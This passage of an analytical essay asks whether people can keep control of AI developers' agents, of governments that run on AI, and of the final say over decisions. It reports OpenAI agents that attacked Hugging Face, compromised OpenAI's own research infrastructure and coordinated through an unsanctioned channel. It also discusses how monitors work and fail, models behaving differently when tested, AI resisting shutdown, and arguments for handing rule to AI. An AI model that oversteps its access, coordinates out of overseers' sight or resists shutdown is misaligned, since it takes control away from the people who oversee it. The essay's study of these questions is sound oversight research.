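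So the third premise is true, but moving trust from an agent to a monitor can also reduce how much trust people need. A monitor has a narrower job than the agent it watches, so people can test it more thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether its monitors notice. People can also use a weaker and better-understood model as the monitor. Similarly, shareholders who hire auditors still have to trust somebody, but an auditor with one task and a separate employer is easier to trust than the company's managers.

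How much an AI monitor helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it watches. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the review would have helped, but the other two thirds would still have got through. The danger is greater if the two systems are nearly the same, because two copies of one model may miss the same faults. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one wrote.

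More ambitious methods remain unproven. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues found progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading company using such a method in production. They also note that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for deploying a powerful and possibly misaligned model based on such controls.

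### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. The agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel.

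OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of systems that it built, ran on its own machines and was supposed to be watching. It also shows that people could regain control at this level of capability, since OpenAI could still turn the service off. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That worry is reasonable, because a more capable group of agents might hide its activity for longer or make the shutdown harder, but the July incident doesn't show how much more capable they would have to be.

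### The case for building only bounded tools

Aguirre thinks that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and that people should therefore not build it. One of his reasons is that developers understand too little about the systems they train. He argues that a very capable system would be safe only if it were completely obedient or deeply committed to what people care about, and that nobody knows how to guarantee either. Training can make a system behave as if it cares, but a psychopath can behave that way too, so the behavior doesn't show that the system cares.

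He adds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and influence the people around it. An AI told to make money or reduce pollution would have these reasons, though neither goal is harmful, and would resist its overseers once it could do so successfully. Even an obedient superintelligence could lead to war, because a government that saw a rival about to gain one would see a threat to its own survival and might attack first.

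His alternative is to keep building powerful tools without combining high intelligence, broad generality and strong autonomy in one system. A program can predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, but that is all it does, and people decide how to use its predictions. A driverless car acts on its own but can only drive. People can test systems like these on the tasks they will perform, which is much harder with a system that can take up any task and choose its own methods.

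The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody knows how" to "nobody will be able to". Doctors prescribe some drugs without understanding how they work, after trials have shown them to be safe. Tests of frontier models are less reliable than drug trials, because the models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a capable AI will not necessarily seek resources or resist shutdown, because whether it has reasons to do so depends on how developers built it and on its constraints. OpenAI, which is trying to build such systems, concedes part of Aguirre's point, saying that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

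Aguirre's limit would also be hard to enforce. Fable 5.2, which can direct a thousand other agents, is already fairly general and autonomous, so companies might have to give up products they sell today. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and no state could verify that its rivals had stopped.

They do not regard control as impossible in every case, and their argument leaves room for it at a slower pace of development. Their strongest warning is about fully automated AI research at top speed. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They say losing control would then be "highly likely and the default", because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse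 the later stages without risking disaster.

### Help from AI, more time and reserved decisions

Some researchers hope AI will improve human oversight as fast as it increases the need for it. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Anthropic has tried using AI to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers found methods that closed 23% of this gap. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

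The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Safety research is hard to automate where nobody can write such rules. People also have to rely on the agents' safety research before they know how to tell whether agents can be trusted. This need not be circular if today's models are trustworthy enough to help check slightly better ones, but an early mistake could pass to every later system.

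Another proposal is to slow development so that people have time to catch up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing development outweigh the drawbacks.

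Slowing work on one AI model can shift that work to others. The hacking risks that delayed Astra's release in August also led OpenAI to restrict where staff could run the model. According to OpenAI, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, slowing C_AI closes the gap only if C_control keeps growing in the meantime. Mint reports that in one sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work.

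People could also hand over most decisions and reserve a few. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A company makes few such decisions in a year and can take weeks over each, so speed and volume matter much less. This is the most practical of the replies, but it can leave people in the position of a president who relies on one adviser's briefings. If staff know what a model did in training only from summaries that another model wrote, they may decide freely but on false information. Some people would have to keep reading raw results to protect the reserved decisions.

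### What would count as evidence

If a company audited its staff's understanding of their work every few months, the results would be much better evidence about review than counts of undone changes. If staff could still explain their work once Claude led 80% of it instead of 26%, the first premise would look wrong, at least about volume. Repeated failures to explain it would support the premise, as would serious faults found years later in code no person had reviewed. The number of human interventions is harder to interpret because it falls both when agents improve and when supervisors stop paying attention.

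The second premise, about competition, would be tested if one developer kept strict human approval for a year or more while its rivals dropped it. The premise would be in serious doubt if that developer stayed among the leaders, and would gain strong support if the developer fell behind and then dropped the requirement too.

Researchers can test monitors against each new, more capable generation of models. If weaker monitors keep catching stronger models that testers have told to cheat, confidence in AI oversight should grow. If monitors start to fail once the gap in ability passes a certain size, that would support Aguirre's view and show developers roughly where to stop. These tests can't settle the question for superintelligence, because nobody can safely build one to see whether the monitors work.

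Reserving decisions for people can fail if those people never dare to make them. OpenAI's pause in July came after a public embarrassment and lasted two weeks. It would be much stronger evidence that people still make these decisions if a developer stopped for six months because of something only its own staff had seen, while its competitors carried on.

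## Can people keep control of political institutions that run on AI?

A developer can keep some control of its AI by reserving a few decisions for its staff. Citizens have a harder job because they must control both a government and the AI it uses, and voting is only one of their means of doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have looked after people largely because they could not run a country without them. The paper predicts that governments will listen to people less if AI can do the work instead, even where elections carry on as before. It calls this slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment, and the process doesn't require AI systems to rebel or anybody to plan it.

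### How a state could stop needing its people

Suppose a government wants to save money by closing half the country's schools. Employers object because they will run short of trained staff, and the finance ministry objects because untrained people pay less tax. Teachers go on strike. Police officers have children too, and may be slow to break up protests. The government would probably drop the plan long before it could lose the next election.

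Every obstacle except the election exists because the government needs people. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights, because a state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had to offer something in return. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

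AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens one step at a time. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the state can fund itself by taxing the profits and has less reason to pay for schools. If they run the surveillance and the drones, the government needs fewer officers who might refuse to act against a crowd. If they process the paperwork, there are fewer clerks to soften a harsh rule. Governments would have ordinary reasons for each step, such as keeping up with rival states, saving money and avoiding bribery.

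People would still have the vote, so the argument must also show why it would matter less. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and voters to find the government's decisions harder to understand or criticise. In their milder outcome, crime is low and services are good, but people have little say. In the worse one, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage. This step is weaker than the steps about taxes and soldiers, because people can vote on results without understanding the decisions behind them, as parents might when a school closes.

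### How the economy and culture feed in

The paper also predicts that people will lose influence over the economy and culture. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Workers replaced by AI lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. In culture, harmful ideologies have needed living believers, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out with them. AI systems could spread such ideologies whether or not any believers survived.

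A loss of human control in one area can cause losses in others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the money on lobbying against limits on AI, and some on advertising that makes AI managers seem normal. The rules loosen, customers stop minding and competitors follow, so the industry has even more to spend the next year. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both governments and public attitudes.

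They also think that using one system to repair another can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for money instead of the government depending on them. If officials regulate AI-made media, they gain power over what citizens may see. Giving citizens more direct votes would help whoever shapes their opinions.

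These connections can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the connections have no built-in tendency to protect human interests, so they could either help or harm people. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, so public opinion can still restrain a very rich industry.

### Three separate claims

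People who discuss gradual disempowerment often treat three claims as one: that officials hand decisions to AI, that citizens lose leverage over officials, and that laws become too complex for people to follow. Any of these can be true without the others.

Officials can hand over decisions to AI while citizens keep their leverage. If an AI system decided every building permit in a town, but the council still depended on local taxes and faced an election each year, angry residents could have the system switched off within months.

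Citizens can also lack leverage over their government where no official uses AI. In an absolute monarchy funded by oil, human ministers may make every decision and write short, clear laws, yet the public may be unable to change any of them.

Law became hard to follow long before AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how companies that profit from complicated American taxes have lobbied against simpler ways to file. When a federal agency proposes a rule, a campaign may send in a million identical comments, but the agency's lawyers focus on the industry's technical submissions because these show them the arguments they could face in court. Citizens can read all of it online but cannot take part effectively.

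Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In user feedback data, the potential for disempowerment rose over time, for uncertain reasons. These findings suggest that individuals hand over decisions to AI, but they aren't evidence of whether governments still need people.

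### What oil states show about leverage

Oil gives a government money that it does not have to collect from its citizens, so oil-rich states offer a rough test of the leverage claim. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea of the "rentier state", which lives on payments from abroad, and argued that governments that don't need to tax become less accountable. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the comparison to AI and called their idea the "intelligence curse", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises.

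The evidence that oil hinders democracy is fairly strong. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that something else about these countries, such as weak institutions, might explain both their dependence on oil and their lack of democracy. They followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found no strong effect of oil before the 1970s. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers,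 and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept better contracts. If Andersen and Ross are right, the comparison with AI depends on whether governments or companies collect the gains. A state that took over its AI industry would look much more like an oil state than one where the profits stay with private firms, although those firms could have a great deal of political influence.

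The comparison also has limits. According to Ross, oil's most robust effect is to keep autocracies from becoming democratic, and the evidence that it brings down existing democracies is weaker. That offers some reassurance to voters in democracies such as France or Japan, but not to people in autocracies. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that Norway, the usual counterexample, puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. *Crude Democracy*, which draws on fieldwork in Latin America and Africa, argues that oil can promote democracy as well as autocracy, through different mechanisms.

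Researchers disagree about how oil has its effect, and even about what the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that some scholars use the term to mean that regimes become less democratic, while others mean that autocracies last longer. Low taxes may make citizens less demanding, but rulers can also use oil money to buy support, in which case how a government spends money matters more than where it came from. Most other minerals don't seem to have the same effect, which is a problem for the theory that the cause is government income that doesn't come from taxes.

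The comparison with oil may also understate the effect of AI. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, whereas the states Kulveit and colleagues imagine would need few.

### A worked example of a changing tax base

A government could have plenty of money and need the country's workers much less. Suppose a country has a national income of 1,000 billion dollars, of which 600 billion is wages and 400 billion is profits and other income from capital. The government taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%. AI then doubles national income, but wages fall to 400 billion. In the last column, the government adds an AI tax that brings revenue back to its old share of national income.

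| Billions of dollars | Today | After AI, same taxes | After AI, with an AI tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tax on wages | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Tax on capital income | 80 | 320 | 320 |
| AI tax | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Total revenue | 320 | 480 | 640 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 32% | 24% | 32% |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 75% | 33% | 25% |

Even without a new tax, the government collects 50% more money, but the economy has grown by 100%. If the cost of hospitals and pensions grows with the economy, the government is short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model fitted to the 27 EU countries, where automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output.

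Raising taxes on wages could only just fill the gap. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that wage taxes can raise as a share of national income, s/(1 + εs), where s is the share of income that goes to wages and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when wages are 60% of it, but only 18% when wages are 20%, as in the example. The government in the example needs 32%, and its tax on capital income brings in 16%. Wage taxes would have to supply the other 16%, which is twice what they raise at a rate of 40% and close to the 18% limit.

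Today, if a tenth of all workers stopped working in protest, the government would lose 24 billion of its 320 billion dollars in revenue, or 7.5%, and more if machines stood idle without them. After AI, with the new tax, it would lose 16 billion out of 640 billion, or 2.5%. Without the new tax, it would lose 3.3%, so the tax solves the budget problem but slightly weakens the workers' position. If five companies pay most of the AI tax, the government has good reason to listen to them.

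This can happen without a fall in wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies a technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise wages. If wages in the example rose to 700 billion dollars while national income doubled, workers would be better off, but their taxes would drop from 75% of revenue to 52%. The size of any change is uncertain, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely. The example shows only how the government could come to depend less on workers, and the oil studies only partly answer whether it would then neglect them.

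### Who decides when governments use AI now

Governments already use AI widely, though mostly not to make final decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* counts 3,611 uses that American federal agencies had reported by spring 2026. The agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, which means they must meet minimum risk-management standards. The total doesn't show whether people or AI make the decisions, because a tool that transcribes meetings and one that recommends refusing a benefit each count as one use.

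Albania went furthest in appearing to give an AI a government office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over awarding government contracts to end corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so he legally makes the decisions. But if officials accepted every winner Diella chose, this would be a decision-handoff, and whoever set Diella's criteria would have great power over public money.

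In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help write laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The country's rulers still decide what becomes law. The Emirates have no elected parliament that can block a law, so changing who drafts laws takes no power from voters.

Other uses affect what officials know. The British government built a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's replies to a consultation into themes. The Scottish Government tried it in 2025 on a consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results and ministers kept the decision, but a complaint that fits no theme may never reach them. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. He also had human advisers, so he was in a better position than a president with a single source of briefings.

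AI advice can also fail to change anything. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried out a system for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings and often acted late.

These cases are evidence that officials are handing drafting, sorting and perhaps some decisions to AI, but not that citizens have lost leverage, because all of these governments except the Emirates' still depend on wage earners' taxes and face elections.

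### Would loyal AI advisers protect people?

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the danger disappears if developers solve alignment. Everyone could then have an AI adviser that understood politics and represented their interests. Leaders could ask theirs whether a policy would cost them power, and would have good reason to listen.

Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their proposals, but they argue that aligning each system is not enough. Every AI system in a country might do exactly what its user asked while the country moved in a direction nobody wanted, much as drivers who each follow their navigation systems can cause a traffic jam.

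Defenders of their argument also use a thought experiment about two rival groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defenders predict that the first group wins, though by the end its people are no longer in charge. Critics answer that the condition is only a slight disadvantage if the AI is trustworthy, because people can let it do all the work and keep only the right to decide what to do with the proceeds. The disagreement depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once, for example by a few months spent making the AI reliable, or again with each new generation of AI.

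AI advisers would help most with complex law. If an adviser can explain a 900-page bill accurately in ten minutes, voters could understand more legislation than they do now. Advisers could also help people organise, but they would do less to give citizens leverage over a government that no longer needs their taxes, because understanding that problem does not solve it. Who builds the adviser also matters, because one that follows its maker's rules and the law might describe the problem clearly but refuse to help with a protest that the government had banned.

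### Would ownership and votes protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also notes that people will continue to own companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition gives owners reasons to let AI manage their money, but no obvious reason to let AI own it.

Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered a version of this objection in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings once owned everything but became figureheads. These examples show that people can keep their titles and lose their power. But the aristocrats and kings lost it to other people, in factories and parliaments, so the examples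 do not show that power would pass to AI. The aristocrats and kings also started with a great deal, whereas many workers own almost no shares.

Voters have a somewhat better defence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the remedy for political disempowerment must be political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) helps explain why such rights last. In its formal model, an elite chooses how much wealth to share and always shares just enough to prevent a revolt. Threats of revolt pass, so a promise made under threat means little later unless people turn it into something durable, such as the vote or a constitutional right. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was higher.

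This supports both sides. Rights can last after the threat of revolt that won them has passed, so a government that no longer feared its citizens would not immediately abolish elections. But if automated policing made revolt hopeless, citizens would have little to bargain with when the government began to weaken those rights, and little chance of winning new ones.

### Where would the power go?

A government that needs its citizens less has more freedom, but that alone doesn't determine who benefits. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that power passes to AI systems, some of which might in effect own themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects power to go to a small economic and political elite, because AI would break the mutual dependence between classes that supports democratic institutions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees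 that control by an elite is the likelier danger. It guesses that humanity as a whole losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could lose control in practice if they had truthful AI advice.

Bullock and colleagues describe a third possibility. If AI strengthens the state more than society, they expect a despotic government, but if companies and private groups gain more, the state may become too weak to govern. The same technology could therefore have opposite political effects in two countries, depending on who has the best systems.

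This objection limits what Kulveit and colleagues can claim about humanity as a whole, but it does not show that most citizens would keep any influence. A nurse who has no influence over her government gains nothing if the people who do have influence are human.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build a more convincing version of the story. Its author imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, all selling AI that is helpful but subtly flattering. Customers prefer products that tell them all is well, and they come to accept that AI systems may spend some resources on their own aims. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. The scenario depends on AI staying a little misaligned for a long time. The author doubts that it would, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing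 the misalignment.

The same essay argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But the losses may weaken that response. A researcher whom Qureshi interviewed worries that people with less economic weight resist less, and that people who can't tell what is happening don't notice the losses. Sahoo (2026), as summarised in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, describes a similar chain in which officials delegate to AI because people are inefficient, and people then lose the abilities they would need to resist. Both are arguments about what could happen, without measurements of how quickly it would.

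*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions now serve people reasonably well, which gives people something to lose. If a government already ignores most of its citizens, part of what looks like disempowerment by AI may predate AI.

### Token taxes and public ownership

AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens that a model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Irwin and colleagues propose that governments study a tax on these charges. At a 10% rate, the company would pay the government ten cents for each dollar of tokens a customer buys. The tax would apply only to use by final customers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so poorer countries without AI companies would get a share.

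Companies could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which own the computers, to check the count. The provider would first try to verify it from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings. The problem remains unsolved for models that people run on their own machines.

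To raise the 160 billion dollars in the worked example, such a tax would need a rate of 40% if final customers bought 400 billion dollars' worth of AI services. Customers would presumably buy less at that price. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested this in a simulated economy and found that a tax on AI reduced the activity it taxed, but revenue still rose with the rate throughout the range tested. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further risks, such as companies moving to countries with lower taxes or lobbying for loopholes.

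A token tax doesn't stop officials from handing decisions to AI or make laws readable. Its effect on citizens' leverage over the government depends on who pays the tax and who controls the money. If customers buy AI services with their own earnings, the government still has a reason to care about their incomes, but if their incomes are government payments, the state is mostly taxing its own money. Irwin and colleagues make a good argument that citizens should get the tax into law while governments still need them.

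In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026) worries that people who live on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor govern would be comfortable but have nothing to withhold. He suggests public claims on the gains from automation and democratic control of the infrastructure that AI depends on. A payment that parliament can cut next year gives people much less security than shares they hold in their own names, or a fund like Norway's that is hard to raid. Shares also carry votes, although small shareholders seldom decide anything.

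### Reserving offices for humans

A law could require that every minister, judge or police officer be a person, but a human minister could still let an AI system make the decisions. In Albania, for example, Diella, an AI system, could choose all the government's contracts even though the prime minister, Edi Rama, is a person. The law would need to come with staff who can work out an answer without the system, and enough time for them to do so.

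Reserving offices for humans gives people more leverage where many of them carry out orders. A thousand human police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which matters far more than whether a human minister signs the order. But the rule would sacrifice a lot of value, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the temptation to get around it. A country that kept a human army could also fall behind a neighbour that did not. They therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, which need international agreement to work.

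Other remedies address temporary powers and complex law. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that emergency AI systems expire automatically and that independent boards have the power to revoke an agency's permission to use AI. An expiry date makes officials justify keeping the system, whereas under an ordinary law objectors have to justify ending it. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring that AI systems or their output be understandable to people, and measuring how complex legislation becomes. A legislature could test whether a new benefits law is understandable by asking ordinary citizens to read it and say whether a sample family qualifies.

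Citizens also have some leverage that doesn't depend on their work or taxes. Holmes points out that data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, and that 71% of Americans in a March 2026 Gallup survey opposed having one in their area. This may be the most practical leverage available now, and people used it in the November votes. But it lasts only while companies need local consent, and a government that wanted data centres badly enough could override local planning rules or force landowners to sell.

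## Should people keep the final say?

People who vote down a data centre to keep some leverage over their government assume that they ought to have that leverage. Some philosophers and AI researchers question this. They argue that if AI systems could one day govern much better than people, people would do great harm by insisting on governing, as an ageing surgeon with shaking hands does by refusing to retire.

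### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they keep thinking about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of a utilitarian blogger, who judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce.

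Part of the argument is that AI systems could have better characters than people. Evolution made people only somewhat kind and honest, whereas developers can train AI systems with moral aims. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude's preferences were stable enough for the job. Superintelligent systems would also be better at hard factual questions, such as how to stop a small group from using some future weapon to destroy a civilisation, and could decide quickly in crises that moved too fast for a cabinet.

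The essay puts most weight on moral error. Past societies persecuted people for their race or religion, started needless wars and tortured prisoners, and ours is probably not the first to avoid mistakes of that size. One possible mistake today is ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. A much larger future mistake could be mistreating digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own. If such minds are possible, computers could run enormous numbers of them, and their owners might treat them as equipment.

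AI advisers could point out such errors while people kept the final say, but Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore the advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People would accept the advice they least minded hearing, so they would keep the errors they least wanted to give up.

Small moral disagreements could matter enormously in a future that spans galaxies. One theory of population ethics favours creating as many lives worth living as possible, even if each is barely pleasant. Another counts a new life as good only if it is happier than some set level. The second theory's ideal future might have 1% of the possible value when judged by the first theory, and the first theory's ideal might be worse than nothing when judged by the second.

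Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future that nobody steered by moral values would have less than 1%. If these guesses are right, continued human rule would probably waste more than 99% of the possible value. The percentages are not based on measurements, and they depend on AI systems being able to find moral truths, if there are any, on which philosophers have failed to agree.

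Before people hand over most critical decisions, the essay asks for six things:

1. Strong evidence that the systems are aligned, such as a record of behaving well when they could have misbehaved, or tools that let researchers read their motives.
2. Philosophical aptitude. The systems should want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people do not, and change their minds for good reasons.
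3. No lock-in, which means that the systems would go on revising their values and would not fix the current ones in place.
4. Coherent preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them. Current models do not have these.
5. Enough intelligence for the decisions in question. Most decisions should wait until the systems are immensely superior to people.
6. A period of testing on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by one in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

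The second condition may be the hardest to check. A chess program can be tested by whether it wins, but ethics has no equivalent test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could judge whether an argument was clever and consistent, but not whether it gave the right answer to a question they still disagree about. The first two conditions are also in tension. A reader on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, asked why a system aligned with human values would endorse a morality that conflicts with them.

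### Why people might rule even if they rule worse

Suppose a country has bad schools and slow courts, and its neighbour's officials would run both better. Hardly anyone thinks this gives those officials the right to take over, even if they are honest. A government's legitimacy, its right to rule, seems to depend on more than results.

Several people in the AI industry think people should keep the final say. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future of institutions, writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth is worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

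Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, and that the number of beings who would benefit from handing over the final say would outweigh its value in any case. Bostrom roughly estimates that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that billions of beings would benefit for each person who lost a say.

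This comparison counts minds that nobody has created yet, and whether to create them is one of the decisions at stake. If people chose not to, there would be no digital minds to mistreat. A utilitarian who wants as many happy beings as possible would count that as a terrible loss, but many other people would not. Bentham's Bulldog told a reader that even a small chance of a few people creating digital minds would mean most expected minds are digital. That is a good reason to pass laws about creating them, which human parliaments could do.

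If large numbers of digital minds existed and could suffer, the argument from legitimacy would partly count against human control, because a government that excluded them would be ruling without their consent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving them political rights, which would give them power by ordinary liberal means as their numbers grew. But the owner of a loyal digital voter could copy it a million times the night before an election, and one of Forethought's readers expects powerful people to do this.

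People also have no reliable way to verify an AI system's values, because one with bad motives could behave just as well while people were able to correct it. So the record of good behaviour that Bentham's Bulldog asks for is weakest as evidence of what the system would do once nobody could correct it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That may be true, but it won't help people who have to decide before then.

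Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, he wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, humans will permanently lose control of it and most people could die.

Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise. People would keep complete control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which few people have strong wishes about. This would leave hospitals, police and taxes in human hands, so it gives up much less self-rule than the essay's title suggests. But the AI systems would be far more powerful than people, so the agreement would last only as long as they chose to honor it.

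### Testing the comparisons

Both sides argue by comparison with arrangements that people already accept or reject. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters hand power to elected representatives without feeling robbed. But voters can dismiss a representative at the next election, and one who refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to help them stay. An AI government that ran the police would need nobody's help, so the comparison is fair only for an AI system that people could remove.

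People also leave the world to future generations who will disagree with them, and most would oppose binding their descendants to today's values. Bentham's Bulldog takes this to show that people can accept rulers whose values differ from their own. But each generation has to hand power to the next, whereas AI systems would not have to hand it to anyone. Old and young people also live together for decades and can change one another's minds.

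Few people object that children can't vote, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that badly informed adults have an inalienable right to make hugely consequential decisions for others. But countries exclude children because young children can't yet do something that nearly every adult can, not because adults are better at politics. An economist understands tax policy better than most bus drivers, yet each has one vote. If being less capable than others were enough to lose the vote, most adults would have lost it. Children also grow up, and a court can remove a cruel guardian, but people governed by AI systems that kept improving would stay in the position of children permanently.

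On the other side, Amodei says the argument against autocracy "applies word for word" to government by AI. Autocrats' supporters have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years, and he thinks people should refuse the bargain even if the promise is true. But many common complaints about autocrats might not apply to AI. Autocrats enrich their families, and their ministers are afraid to bring them bad news, whereas a well-designed system might have no family and welcome bad news. The complaint that people have a right to govern themselves does still apply, but Bentham's Bulldog disputes that right.

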